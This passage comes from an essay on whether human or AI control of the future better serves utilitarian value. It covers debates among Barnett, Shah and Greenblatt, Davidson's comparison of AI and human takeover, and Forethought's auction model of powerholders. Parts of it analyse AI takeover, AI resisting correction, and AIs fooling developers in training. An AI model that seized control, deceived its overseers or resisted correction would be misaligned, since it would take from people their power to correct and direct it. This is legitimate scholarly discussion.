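Barnett objected that human values are also drawn anew with each generation. We don't know what the next generation will value, and its values will direct the world after everyone alive now has died. If it is wild to trust unaligned AIs with utilitarianism, he asked, is it also wild to trust our grandchildren? He considered it a bold claim, with little evidence behind it, that moral values are innate. He answered the argument that values have changed slowly over many generations by noting that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago, which suggested to him that it is fragile among humans as well.

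Shah accepts part of this: descendants who believed that the only glory is in war, and who could impose that belief on the reachable universe, would seem pretty bad to him. But he expects his values to correlate more closely with those of future humans than with those of an unaligned AI, because he shares much more background with future humans. That doesn't require values to be innate, since some values might be useful to nearly every human culture but not to a culture of AIs. He also thinks people may soon be able to set their values deliberately instead of leaving them to cultural drift.

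Barnett thought that anyone who took the worry about value drift seriously should try to keep the present generation alive, since its members hold the values at risk. Shah thought it would be far better to spread those values, because many future people will be closer to him morally than many people alive today.

Barnett then asked about other large changes, such as genetically engineering humans, people uploading their minds to computers, and a conscious alien species about as intelligent as we are arriving through a portal. Each would bring in beings less like us than our grandchildren will be, but he doesn't think an impartial utilitarian should expect any of these changes to make the world worse. Shah was fairly relaxed about engineered and uploaded humans. The aliens worried him more than an AI of human ability, because we would have less control over them, but less than unaligned AI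 in general, which might be far more capable than we are.

### Whether utilitarianism is an accident

Barnett suspected that Shah was treating utilitarianism as a lucky accident. On that view, even if 1% of people hold it now, a second draw from all the values that humans might have had would produce far fewer utilitarians. Barnett objected that if utilitarianism is that fragile, future humans won't keep it, and AI is just one of many ways to lose it. If it is instead robust enough to last among humans, he argued, it may be robust enough to appear among AIs.

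He explained his view with an analogy to pyramids. Humans are not very obsessed with building them, so our interest is probably not unusual, and we could easily imagine aliens or AIs that were at least as interested. Pyramids are also simple structures that many civilizations would stumble upon. An instruction to create many good conscious experiences is fairly simple too, at least for beings who have experiences themselves.

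Shah expects AIs to build fewer pyramids than humans, because whatever led humans to build them may not apply to AIs. Perhaps pyramids were easy to build with ancient tools. Barnett answered that this reason no longer applies to humans either, so a pyramid maximizer has no strong reason to prefer humans to AIs today. Shah also raised the weakest point in the analogy with utilitarianism. As far as he knows, nobody wants to maximize the number of pyramids, whereas some people are utilitarians. Without evidence that some humans hold a value, we have no reason to favour humans for its sake.

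Shah is unsure whether utilitarianism was an accident of human history and thinks it more useful to ask why any humans are utilitarians. If the reason is mainly that the view is simple to state in concepts that humans and AIs share, he would agree with Barnett. But he thinks it matters that humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. If he is right, Barnett's dilemma fails, because a moral outlook can reappear in every human generation and still be rare among minds that lack those traits.

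### Empathy and the reversed arguments

Barnett replied that AIs would probably feel pleasure and pain, for the reasons he had given about consciousness. He also expects them to have cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others are experiencing, because it is useful for almost any goal. He granted that they might lack affective empathy, which means sharing others' feelings. But he said, on anecdotal evidence, that explicit utilitarianism seems if anything more common among people with less affective empathy.

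Shah put the probability that an unaligned AI would have affective empathy near zero unless we have some specific reason to expect it, since most detailed claims about what such an AI will be like are false. He also rejected the evidence from humans. Nearly all of them have at least some affective empathy, so the differences among them reveal little about minds that have none.

Shah was also less confident than Barnett about pleasure and pain. They probably help humans learn, but a present-day AI learns by gradient descent, in which an outside procedure measures the AI's errors and adjusts its internal settings. The AI never receives the error as an input, so it is unclear how it could feel the error. Evolution had to fit thinking and learning into a single brain. Shah thought there was about a 20% chance that pleasure and pain are a solution to something like that constraint, a number he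 called very made-up.

Shah also reversed Barnett's arguments to see whether they sounded any worse. Barnett argued that AIs may lack the intuitions that make many humans resist utilitarianism. Shah found it equally plausible that they would lack the intuitions that make some humans favour it, in which case they wouldn't be utilitarians, however few objections they had. Barnett suggested that AIs might care more about reproduction than humans, who seem to want small, rich populations. Shah thought the reverse more likely, since a large majority of humans have at least one child. Barnett added that AIs could produce more moral value per unit of matter. Shah agreed, but said this doesn't predictably affect whether they would be utilitarians. Barnett denied that the reversed arguments were as good as the originals, but didn't explain the difference.

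I think this exchange favours Shah, because he needs to show only that some people have the trait, and can then argue that an AI quite possibly lacks it altogether. Barnett needs to show that an AI would have as much of the trait as humans do on average. But on a linear view, expected value depends on the average. If one person in a thousand has a certain set of values, and each group's share of resources is proportional to its size, an AI with a 0.2% chance of having those values is the better bet.

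### Which AI they had in mind

Part of the disagreement was about the word "unaligned". Barnett used it for an AI that doesn't share the exact preferences of its maker or user. Employees are unaligned with their employers in this sense, yet most are docile and fit into the surrounding culture. He assumed that companies would keep training AIs to behave well toward people even if every alignment researcher quit, using methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters prefer. He guessed that GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, was already more utilitarian than the average human.

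Shah said that if this was the AI under discussion, he might agree with much of Barnett's position, and would describe such an AI as a success at alignment. He also agreed that the value of alignment work is very uncertain from a total utilitarian perspective and might even be negative. Barnett took Shah's answers as support for his thesis. Someone who moves from 50% to 60% confidence that humans are more utilitarian than unaligned AIs after hearing both sides has found only weak reasons to prefer humans.

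But a 60% chance that humans would do better than an AI doesn't measure the expected gain. Suppose humans would achieve 10% of the possible value, and an AI has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of achieving 11%. The AI would probably do worse, and its expected value is only 4.4%. If it instead had a 40% chance of achieving 50%, it would still probably do worse, but its expected value would be 20%, twice that of humans.

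### Greenblatt on reflection

Greenblatt thought that Barnett had mostly missed the important considerations. Barnett's post argued that if AIs serve human consumers, whether they are conscious will depend mainly on what makes production efficient, which would be about the same with or without alignment. Greenblatt expects almost all value to come from agents who deliberately try to create it. A computer whose happiness is a side effect of making goods could hold far less value than one designed to produce as much happiness as possible, so he focuses on the people who would build such computers and on how good their results would be.

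Barnett objected that happiness counts the same whether its cause is selfish or altruistic. Greenblatt didn't dispute that, but answered that there are only about ten billion humans, and a few billion people making themselves happy is a very inefficient way to fill a universe with happiness. Barnett replied that a small, rich human population might then be worse than a much larger population of AIs that each consumed less. Greenblatt considered the value of either population's selfish consumption negligible next to what altruists would create on purpose. He also suspected that AIs would have preferences about outcomes in the world rather than their own experiences. On his account, selfishness lowers the value of human and AI futures about equally, so the comparison depends mostly on the thoughtful altruists on each side.

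He expects thoughtful humans to converge substantially with one another and toward his own broadly utilitarian views, but he expects notably less convergence between himself and AIs. Training could leave an AI with complicated and peculiar values that omit things we care about, and he sees no similar reason to expect that of humans. By "good" he means what he would think good after a long process of reflection that didn't go wrong. Many human intuitions might turn out to be biases that people would drop, including some of the ones Barnett cites against utilitarianism.

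Greenblatt roughly guessed that, from his perspective, control by other humans would achieve 5% to 20% of the possible value, and control by an unaligned AI 1% to 5%. Humans do five times better at the low ends of these ranges and four times better at the high ends, a much smaller advantage than the factor of a thousand in Shah's toy model. Because the ranges meet at 5%, the guesses also allow for humans having no advantage.

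Barnett sees little reason to think that different ways of reflecting would converge. He also asked why someone willing to leave reflection to future humans should refuse to leave it to AIs, if what matters is the outcome. Greenblatt answered that he would be happy with any process that reached the right outcome, but that he has more reason to expect this of humans. He said his case for convergence rested on broad intuitions and some vague historical analysis, and that he was not hugely confident in it.

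Forethought gives several reasons to distrust the historical support. People with different worldviews agree today about health, wealth and autonomy partly because these are useful for almost any goal, and that agreement may end once they can each fill galaxies with what they value most. Social pressure also produces agreement. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Even the appearance of moral progress is suspect, because the people who judge modern values to be an improvement were shaped by those values.

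The essay also compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres are bound to be near each other, but there is no reason to expect that after a hundred miles. If the comparison is apt, starting close to the correct view is not much of an advantage, because human values after long reflection are closer to a random draw, and an AI that starts elsewhere has about the same chance of reaching that view. The advantage Shah describes therefore shrinks if human values move far from where they are now, unless something draws them toward the same place, as Greenblatt expects.

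### Three convergence scenarios

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three scenarios: almost no convergence, convergence among humans only, and broad convergence that includes AIs. Each affects the hedge differently, and the effect can also depend on whether moral realism is true.

Suppose reflection produces almost no convergence. If realism is true, the correct view is one of a great many places where reflection might end, and any particular human or AI is unlikely to reach it. A human-directed future gives more people a chance to reach it, but each who does controls only a small share of the future, so on a linear view it does no better than a single AI with the same chance as each person. Diversity is then a useful hedge only if there are diminishing returns or gains from trade. If anti-realism is true, and the good is whatever I would endorse on reflection, almost nobody else will end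 up sharing my values, though I will hold them and a few people much like me may too. Human direction therefore guarantees my values a small share of the future, while an AI would have to share them by luck. This is close to Shah's toy model, in which human direction is a thousand times better than AI direction but still achieves only a thousandth of the possible value.

If humans converge with one another but not with AIs, human control looks very good under anti-realism, because other people's reflective values would be close to mine, and a future that almost any of them directed would be close to the best by my standards. Diversity among humans would also be nearly pointless. Under realism, the value of human control depends on whether humans converge on the truth. Perhaps only beings with pleasure, pain and empathy can recognize what is good or be moved by it, in which case humans would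 reach the truth and AIs would miss it. But humans' common evolutionary history could also have led them all to the same mistake, and an AI with a different history might then be more likely to be right.

If there is broad convergence, an AI would reach the same view as thoughtful humans, and there would be little to hedge against. Moral realism makes this easier to explain, because very different minds could discover the same moral facts. The AI would still have to act on what it discovered. Forethought distinguishes wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, from wanting some particular thing that happens to be best. Someone who would keep helping the poor even after learning that something else was better has only the second kind of motive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to make paperclips whether or not making them was best could know every moral truth and still make them.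 If anti-realism is true, broad convergence would require human and AI reflection to reach the same conclusions without independent moral facts to guide them.

The scenario in which only humans converge is therefore the best one for human control, provided that they converge on the right view, but it doesn't support the case for diversity. Even a modest credence in this scenario can dominate the calculation. If we give it a 10% probability, and expect humans to achieve half of the possible value in it while an AI achieves none, human control gains 5 points out of 100 in expectation, compared with about a tenth of a point in the toy model.

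### Option value

The commenter calebp argued in the same thread that total utilitarians should support alignment work even if they think Barnett is right about its direct value. The argument is that people who are still in control can let AIs spread through the universe with inhuman values if they learn that the AIs are conscious and that this would be good. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value." Christiano had made a similar point about successors in 2018.

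Barnett answered that this gives human values an arbitrary priority. The present generation will die and somebody will replace it, he argued, so its choice is between replacement by human children over several decades and a risk of replacement by AIs that comes with a chance of much longer lives for people now alive. On this view, delay is neutral only if we already think the values of the human species are special.

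Greenblatt disagrees with Barnett about most things here but thought this reply was partly right. Keeping humans in control preserves option value from your perspective only if you expect humanity to see things roughly as you do and to choose reasonably. If humans would spend everything on consumption no matter what they learned about AI minds, they would never use the option. So its value depends on how likely humans are to recognize a better successor and then make way for it.

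Even so, humans in control could hand power to AIs later, while an AI that had seized control would be unlikely to hand it back. Another commenter made a version of this point that doesn't favour humans as such, arguing that a weak, badly made AI that took over too early might cause extinction or lock in bad values, and so prevent better AIs from appearing. Greenblatt also noted that Barnett's views seem to imply that we shouldn't leave the matter to chance. If humans would waste nearly everything and an AI might do better, then on those views we should campaign for humanity to pass most of its resources to a carefully designed successor whose moral views people could accept without knowing what position they would occupy.

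### Takeover by an AI or by a human

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares an AI that takes over the world with a person or small group who uses AI to do the same. Because both lead to a future with a single goal, or nearly so, the comparison leaves diversity out and addresses whether a human ruler is likely to be better than an AI one. Davidson, who works at Forethought, called the piece a rough research note.

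Davidson first compares humans and AIs on average, and thinks that AIs are morally better. People fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas the AI models of early 2025 were mostly patient, honest and kind. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still rewards this, because society can't watch people constantly or see their thoughts. Developers can monitor an AI far more closely during training and try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson admits that developers may increasingly, by accident, reward superhuman AIs for fooling them.

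But we have to ask what a human or AI ruler is probably like given that they seized power, since an average one wouldn't. Suppose we score everyone's values on a scale where higher is better, and human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AIs average 1, but we know much less about them, so their standard deviation is 3. If only those who score below −2 would seize power, about 2% of humans and 16% of AIs would do so. Those humans average about −2.4 and those AIs about −3.6, so the AIs that take over have worse values than the humans who do, even though AIs are better on average. The numbers are invented, but Davidson draws a graph with the same shape.

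Davidson then argues that the graph is misleading, because whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their long-term goals are than on whether they respect the law, other people's property and the wish of others to share control. Many agents with excellent goals would gain by taking over. So an AI takeover is strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI cooperative and willing to accept correction, but only moderate evidence that they failed to give it good goals. He also doubts that AIs will want alien things, since humans and AIs seem to divide the world into similar concepts. AIs' values might change beyond recognition as they learned more, but human values have changed that much over the last thousand years and could do so again.

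People also differ enormously in how moral they are, and those who would take over the world are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. A human ruler might also be vengeful or sadistic, which could produce a future worse than an empty one, and developers have no reason to train such traits into an AI. On the other hand, some people behave badly only to gain power and might stop once they had it. Davidson thinks it matters a great deal that an AI able to take over would be too competent to make disastrous mistakes over threats and commitments, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too. On balance, he leans toward thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

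Davidson sees his reliance on the models available when he wrote as the main weakness in his argument. Developers may do most of their later training in automated environments that reward finished software or successful research. This could leave an AI with drives such as making progress every minute, avoiding unnecessary work and beating the clock, and an AI that ran the universe on those drives might create almost nothing of value. Davidson suggests training AIs in simulated companies instead, where they would deal with colleagues and customers and developers would sometimes grade how they behaved.

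Even if he is right about human dictators, the result doesn't apply to a future in which many people share control. Ordinary people would not have had to seize power, so there is no reason to condition on a takeover when judging them. In the invented example they would average 0, well above both kinds of usurper. The AI in premise 5 is different because it has control only if it took over. Barnett's well-behaved AI employees would also have to be judged without conditioning on a takeover, and they would average 1.

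But the scale in the example runs from cruel to kind. On a linear view, a kind ruler who left billions of galaxies empty would achieve little more than a selfish one.

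## How many independent value systems a future needs

A ruler who shared power with other people and had no use for most galaxies might happily sell them to someone who wanted them. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses MacAskill's simple model of such a sale to estimate how many powerholders a good future needs.

### The auction

The model has three types of powerholder. One type, called bodhisattvas after the Buddhist term, holds the correct values and is strongly motivated to act on them. Forethought imagines that bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with societies of diverse, flourishing beings.

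Rivals also want as many resources as they can get, but their goals are resource-incompatible with those of the bodhisattvas, meaning that the same galaxy can't give both most of what they want. A rival might want space to stay pristine, want galaxies full of copies of himself, or have a different idea of what it is for a mind to flourish.

Easygoers have wants that a modest amount of resources can satisfy, such as a Milky Way full of happy humans.

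After a period of very fast AI progress, somebody auctions off the resources of space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and the nearest galaxies, but the distant ones stay cheap, and bodhisattvas and rivals buy them. If each buyer has the same amount to spend on average, the fraction of the possible value that the future achieves is

B/(B + R)

where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R is the number of rivals. The formula ignores the nearby galaxies because they are a tiny part of the total.

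Suppose there are 1,000 powerholders, with one bodhisattva, one rival and 998 easygoers. The bodhisattva has 0.1% of the money but ends up with about half of the distant galaxies. If each powerholder had kept a thousandth of the universe and never traded, the bodhisattva would have had only 0.1% of those galaxies.

### From the auction to a formula

Forethought states the result for large numbers of powerholders and draws a curve for smaller numbers. The curve's formula follows from the model's assumptions. Suppose there are N powerholders, each independently a bodhisattva with probability p, a rival with probability q, and otherwise an easygoer.

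All N are easygoers with probability (1 − p − q)^N. In that case nobody wants the distant galaxies, and the future achieves almost nothing. In every other case there is at least one buyer. Any given buyer is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so on average that is also the fraction of buyers who are bodhisattvas, however many buyers there are. Multiplying this fraction by the probability of having a buyer gives

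expected value = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

The table applies the formula to a case where one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva. Rivals are equally rare in the middle column, while one person in 100 is a rival in the right-hand column.

| Powerholders | Rivals 1 in 10,000 | Rivals 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 1% |

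The middle column is consistent with the earlier result that, on a linear view, dividing resources has the same expected value as a lottery for all of them. Value is still linear in resources, but the bodhisattvas' resources are no longer proportional to their numbers, because the easygoers don't compete for distant galaxies. Without trade, the expected value would be 0.01% in every row.

Once there are enough powerholders to make a buyer nearly certain, the future has the same expected value as a lottery held only among bodhisattvas and rivals. Increasing the number of powerholders can therefore multiply the expected value by at most 1/(p + q). This limit is 5,000 when each type makes up one in 10,000 people, and less than ten when a tenth of people are rivals. After a buyer is nearly certain, extra powerholders only make the result more predictable. In the first case, 100,000 powerholders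 include about 20 buyers, and the fraction achieved typically differs from 50% by about 11 percentage points. With a million powerholders, it differs by about 3.5 points.

Commenters discussed the same point on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a forum summary of their essay on convergence that appeared before the model. OscarD wrote that concentrating power in a random few changes only the variance, unless trade makes the first 10% of power, when held by people with good values, much more than a tenth as valuable as all of it. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had meant to make.

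For premise 4, the table's percentages show how likely a lone AI would have to be to have the correct goal and act on it in order to match the human-directed future. The AI would need a 43% chance with 10,000 powerholders and rare rivals, but only a 0.01% chance against one human ruler drawn at random.

### How rare bodhisattvas might be

The number of powerholders a future needs depends mostly on p and q, and nobody has measured either. Forethought estimates p by multiplying three guesses:

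- Between 0.1% and 50% of people are committed to using most of their resources to do the most good, as they see it.
- Between 10% and 50% of those people would reflect in the right way.
- Between 1% and 100% of the people who pass both tests have the right moral intuitions to start from.

The product, which is the chance that a given powerholder is a bodhisattva, is between one in a million and one in four. At one in four, a group of ten powerholders would have a 94% chance of including at least one bodhisattva, while at one in a million, a group of a million would have only a 63% chance.

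Because bodhisattvas could be anywhere from very rare to fairly common, Forethought expects each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders to add about the same amount of value. If we treat each order of magnitude between one in a million and one in four as equally likely, each tenfold increase adds nearly 20 percentage points to the chance that there are enough powerholders to expect a bodhisattva. The gains level off quickly once there are about 100,000 to a million powerholders.

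The geometric midpoints of the three guesses multiply to about one in 2,000. If that is right, 10,000 powerholders would include about five bodhisattvas, and most of the gain from adding powerholders would come before their number reached a million. The guesses may also be too high. They concern the view the essay's author would endorse on reflection, and other people probably share many of the author's starting intuitions. If moral realism is true and the correct view is as alien as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the 1% floor for having the right intuitions looks high.

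The frequency of rivals matters as much. Forethought finds it plausible that rivals are about as common as bodhisattvas, since both must care about galaxies they will never visit. This shared concern is also why they want the same resources. But someone who cares about distant galaxies for a bad reason needs neither good intuitions nor careful reflection, so rivals could easily be much more common. If they are, the value stops growing at a low level once the number of powerholders exceeds 1/q, as in the right-hand column of the table.

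### Whether the easygoing stay easygoing

The model's main assumption about human nature is that most people are easygoers. Forethought defends this by pointing out that few people today care much about very distant galaxies, but concedes that people might want more resources if they reflected on their preferences, if they had satisfied all their modest wants, or if technology let them benefit personally from consuming huge amounts.

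There is some evidence for the concession. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that billionaires give only a slightly larger fraction of their wealth to charity than the middle class does, despite being many orders of magnitude richer. This suggests that people keep finding uses for money long after they have met their basic needs, though it doesn't show that the rich want galaxies.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a more direct reason for doubt. After superintelligent AI, people will be extremely wealthy and will quickly satisfy any preferences with diminishing returns. If they also have any linear preferences, even faint ones, those will determine how they spend the rest. For example, someone who mainly wants a comfortable life but would slightly prefer more copies of himself is easygoing while he is poor, but will compete with others for resources once he is rich.

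The same essay predicts that people with no linear preferences at all will end up with few resources. They dislike risk, so they will trade distant claims that might turn out to be worthless, perhaps because aliens already occupy those galaxies, for guaranteed resources near Earth. This supports the auction, but the buyers would then include everyone with even a slight linear preference.

The result changes if even a few easygoers become rivals. Suppose bodhisattvas and rivals are each one in 10,000 at first, and then one easygoer in a hundred becomes a rival. The upper limit on the future's expected value falls from 50% to about 1%. It falls to 0.1% if one in ten becomes a rival, and to 0.01% if all of them do, the same as under a single ruler chosen at random. People with linear preferences could still agree to fund a moral public good, something they all value a little, but the auction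 alone would no longer produce a good future.

### Copies and shared mistakes

N in the formula is the number of independent draws, which can be far smaller than the number of people in power. Forethought assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as two randomly selected living humans, and calls this assumption a major limitation. People who seize power together are likely to have similar backgrounds, as the employees of one AI company do.

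If 10,000 powerholders belong to 100 equal blocs, and the members of each bloc share one value system, the future is worth what 100 independent powerholders would achieve. That is 1%, rather than the 43% that 10,000 independent powerholders would achieve. Forethought thinks this problem is smaller when power is more widely distributed, because the owners of capital, for example, are a more varied group than the members of one conspiracy.

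Similar people may become less similar over time. OscarD suggested modeling moral reflection as a random walk, in which the distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time and stays about 1.4 times either person's distance from the start. A close-knit group that reflected for long enough would therefore develop many value systems. But a random walk isn't directed toward the correct view, so the group could become more diverse without increasing p.

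Another kind of dependence affects even a large and varied population. The formula treats p as known, but we are unsure of it, and the uncertainty is shared by everyone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that something all humans share, such as our evolutionary history, prevents any of us from reaching the correct view. Half of the expected value would then be lost, and the model's plateau would fall from 50% to 25%. This would happen with a thousand powerholders or eight billion, because adding more humans can't correct a mistake that all humans make.

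How many people hold power can also affect what kind of people they are. Someone who always wants more is more likely to fight for power than someone who is soon content, so a small group that seized control would probably contain a larger share of insatiable people than the general population does.

### Destroyers

Adding a powerholder of any of the first three types never makes the future worse. But a single powerholder might be able to ruin the future for everyone, so Forethought adds a fourth type, the destroyer. If there is even one destroyer, the value of the future is zero.

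Forethought describes two ways this might happen. A powerholder could start a race to colonize space, which would use space's resources very inefficiently by almost anyone's standards. Or someone could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which part of space drops into a lower-energy state and the change spreads outward, destroying whatever it reaches. Some destroyers, such as "locusts" who want to expand through space as fast as possible, would value the activity itself. Others would be reckless, such as someone who threatened vacuum decay to extort concessions.

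Write d for the probability that a given powerholder is a destroyer. The future has value only if there are no destroyers and at least one buyer. The probability of no destroyers is (1 − d)^N, and the probability of having neither destroyers nor buyers is (1 − d − p − q)^N. Subtracting one from the other gives

expected value = p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − q)^N]

With few powerholders, the chance of adding a bodhisattva outweighs the chance of adding a destroyer, because the future is probably worth close to nothing anyway. Once a bodhisattva is probably present, a destroyer would cause a much larger loss. If bodhisattvas and rivals are each one in 10,000 and destroyers are one in 100,000, expected value peaks at about 41% with roughly 15,000 powerholders, compared with about 39% with 10,000 and 18% with 100,000.

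This best number can be found by setting the slope of the curve to zero, which gives approximately

N = ln(1 + (p + q)/d)/(p + q)

The best number of powerholders varies much less than the frequency of destroyers. Forethought's "wild guess" is that this frequency lies between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. Across that range, the best number goes only from about 5,500 to about 50,000 if bodhisattvas and rivals are each one in 10,000. The frequency of bodhisattvas and rivals matters more. If destroyers are one in 100,000, the best number is about 380 when bodhisattvas and rivals are each one in 100. It is about 91,000 when they are each one in a million, and even then the expected value is only 3%.

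Forethought averages over its guesses and concludes that adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000 and hurts after that. If there are no destroyers, its estimate of the best number is as high as a million. Its overall range is therefore 10,000 to a million, assuming the powerholders are as varied as randomly chosen living humans.

Even if only one in 100 million people were destroyers, a population of eight billion would include about 80 of them, so the model with destroyers gives universal power-sharing an expected value of practically zero. This doesn't justify excluding most of humanity, because the result assumes that one person can destroy the future, which Forethought considers rather unlikely. Other powerholders would probably foresee the danger and could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. The most plausible route to disaster is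 a secret act by someone who has already travelled far away.

The table shows what happens if there is only a 10% chance that a lone destroyer could succeed. Bodhisattvas and rivals are each one in 10,000, and destroyers are one in 100,000.

| Powerholders | A destroyer can succeed | 10% chance that a destroyer can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 43% |
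| 100,000 | 18% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 45% |
| 8,000,000,000 | 0% | 45% |

In the right-hand column, having far too many powerholders lowers the expected value by only a few points, while having far too few removes almost all of it. For the same reason, Forethought worries more about AI-enabled coups by small groups than about more gradual concentrations of power, such as rising wealth inequality. In the model, the expected value would not fall if power passed from a million people to 100,000, but it would fall from 47% to 0.1% if power passed from 100,000 people to ten.

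The remedy for destroyers carries a risk that the model leaves out. Someone must be able to check travellers' commitments and stop those who refuse, and an authority that powerful could become a way to seize control. Whether a coalition of thousands could run such a system together is a separate question from how many value systems the coalition would contain.

The model also assigns rivals' galaxies zero value, never negative value. On bounded views, bad things can already cancel the advantage of spreading resources, and Moorhouse added in his reply to OscarD that the amount of bad could grow with the number of actors, just as the amount of good does.

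The problem can arise on linear views too. If rivals and bodhisattvas are equally common, and a galaxy run by a rival is as bad as one run by a bodhisattva is good, the expected value is zero for any number of powerholders. If a rival's galaxy is instead twice as bad, the expected value is about −0.01% with one ruler and −50% with 100,000 powerholders. Adding powerholders makes it more likely that somebody will use the distant galaxies, which is an improvement only if the people who want them do more good than harm on average.

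### Whether disagreement improves reflection

So far p has been fixed, and powerholders have developed their values separately. But if powerholders argue with one another, diversity might also raise p, each one's chance of reaching the correct view. This could improve the outcome even when adding more powerholders no longer does. For example, if one in 10,000 powerholders is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, doubling only the share of bodhisattvas raises the plateau from 50% to 67%.

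Forethought describes three ways that having more powerholders might help. One is that each powerholder would have equals who are willing to disagree. A dictator may be surrounded by people who depend on him completely and don't dare to argue for values he rejects, and a small group of officials from one administration may be nearly as uniform. Most of this benefit comes from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, or from adding a group with a different ideology. By this reasoning, a coup by an AI company and a government together would be less bad than a coup by either alone.

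As Forethought acknowledges, the benefit depends on powerholders spending time with one another. They could instead retreat into circles of admirers and flattering AIs. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people may deliberately avoid reflection that threatens their identity, ideology or self-interest, or may not reflect in time. Arguably, a secure ruler needs equals less than past rulers did, because courtiers flatter to keep the ruler's favour, while an honest AI adviser could tell him hard truths at no risk to itself. But he would have to want to hear them, and he could order the adviser to be gentler, whereas rivals with their own armies or votes would be harder to silence.

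Powerholders could also champion rare values. For example, nearly everyone might come to believe that only conscious experience matters, even though they would care about another kind of good if somebody pointed it out. A powerholder who already valued that good could have AIs work out the strongest version of the view, then try to persuade the others. In principle anyone could do this, but Forethought argues that people without power might lack access to the necessary AI labour, fear offending the people they depend on, or not be taken seriously.

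Philosophers have made a similar case about ordinary moral life. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post, describes a draft by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who argue that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few may be real advances, as early opposition to slavery was. In *Outline of "Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor"* (2025), Nguyen and Bailey contrast the warrior for justice with the kind, empathetic person, and claim that dividing moral work between such people makes the correct outcome more likely. The work is still in progress, and the claim rests on examples rather than measurement. They also accept limits to useful diversity, and would not welcome Nazis, for example.

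The example of slavery partly counts against Forethought's emphasis on powerholders. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that much moral progress has come from disenfranchised groups that organized and built coalitions despite having little power. But they add that this can't happen in every case. People who will never exist can't campaign on population ethics, and training might leave digital beings sincerely believing that their situation is fine, whatever it is really like. In such cases only third parties can advocate for them, and it would help if some of those third parties had power.

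The last mechanism could make champions unnecessary. Forethought uses "superreflectors" for powerholders who would instruct superintelligent AIs to make the best case for every known human value system and to invent millions of new ones, in search of insights that they and other powerholders might accept on reflection. A single superreflector could find everything the champions would have found, and probably more. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this, so adding powerholders helps only up to about 10,000 of them. If the proportion is one in ten, a group of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one superreflector.

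Even if someone finds an insight, others may not accept it. OscarD suggested that a minority who seek the good might slowly move everyone else toward it over many generations, even if most people never think hard about ethics. Moorhouse replied that false views might spread better than true ones, even among people who reason very well. OscarD thought a steady push toward the truth would still have some effect if truth and persuasiveness were unrelated. The bad case is a truth so convoluted that simpler views consistently beat it, although he thought a simple view might then be close enough to the truth to do well.

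Persuasion also weakens the hedge, because the auction depends on powerholders having different values and persuasion makes their values more alike. Suppose that 100,000 powerholders debate until they all agree, with a 30% chance of agreeing on the correct view. The expected value is then 30%, compared with 50% if they had skipped the debate and bid for galaxies. Debating would be better only if they had more than a 50% chance of agreeing on the correct view, or if anyone who remained unconvinced could still buy some of the galaxies.

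## Trade between value systems, and threats

At the auction, the holders of the correct view buy galaxies that hardly anyone else wants. They can also bargain with people who care about the same things but disagree about what to do with them. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants animals to suffer less. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to poverty charities. Neither changes the other's mind, but Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for poor people is worth a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

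This is a moral trade, an exchange that each party thinks makes the world morally better. Ord's definition is a little wider and includes any trade that differences in moral views make possible. He calls a trade "pure" if both sides think the result is morally better and "mixed" if only one side does, as when Victoria pays a stranger to give up meat. The hedge could use both kinds, because many people who sell distant galaxies will do it for their own benefit.

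Moral trade can work even between direct opponents. In Ord's second case, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they send $2,000 to Oxfam instead. The deal can still work if they have some disagreement about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the two gifts together as worth $500 to their own cause. Both should still agree if they think a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to their own campaign. Pelc (2025) formalizes such deals in an early draft, *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, and thinks they can turn zero-sum contests between, for example, Democrats and Republicans into exchanges that benefit both.

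### A certain 60 or an even chance of 100

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two ideologies racing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each camp values total victory at 100 and total defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

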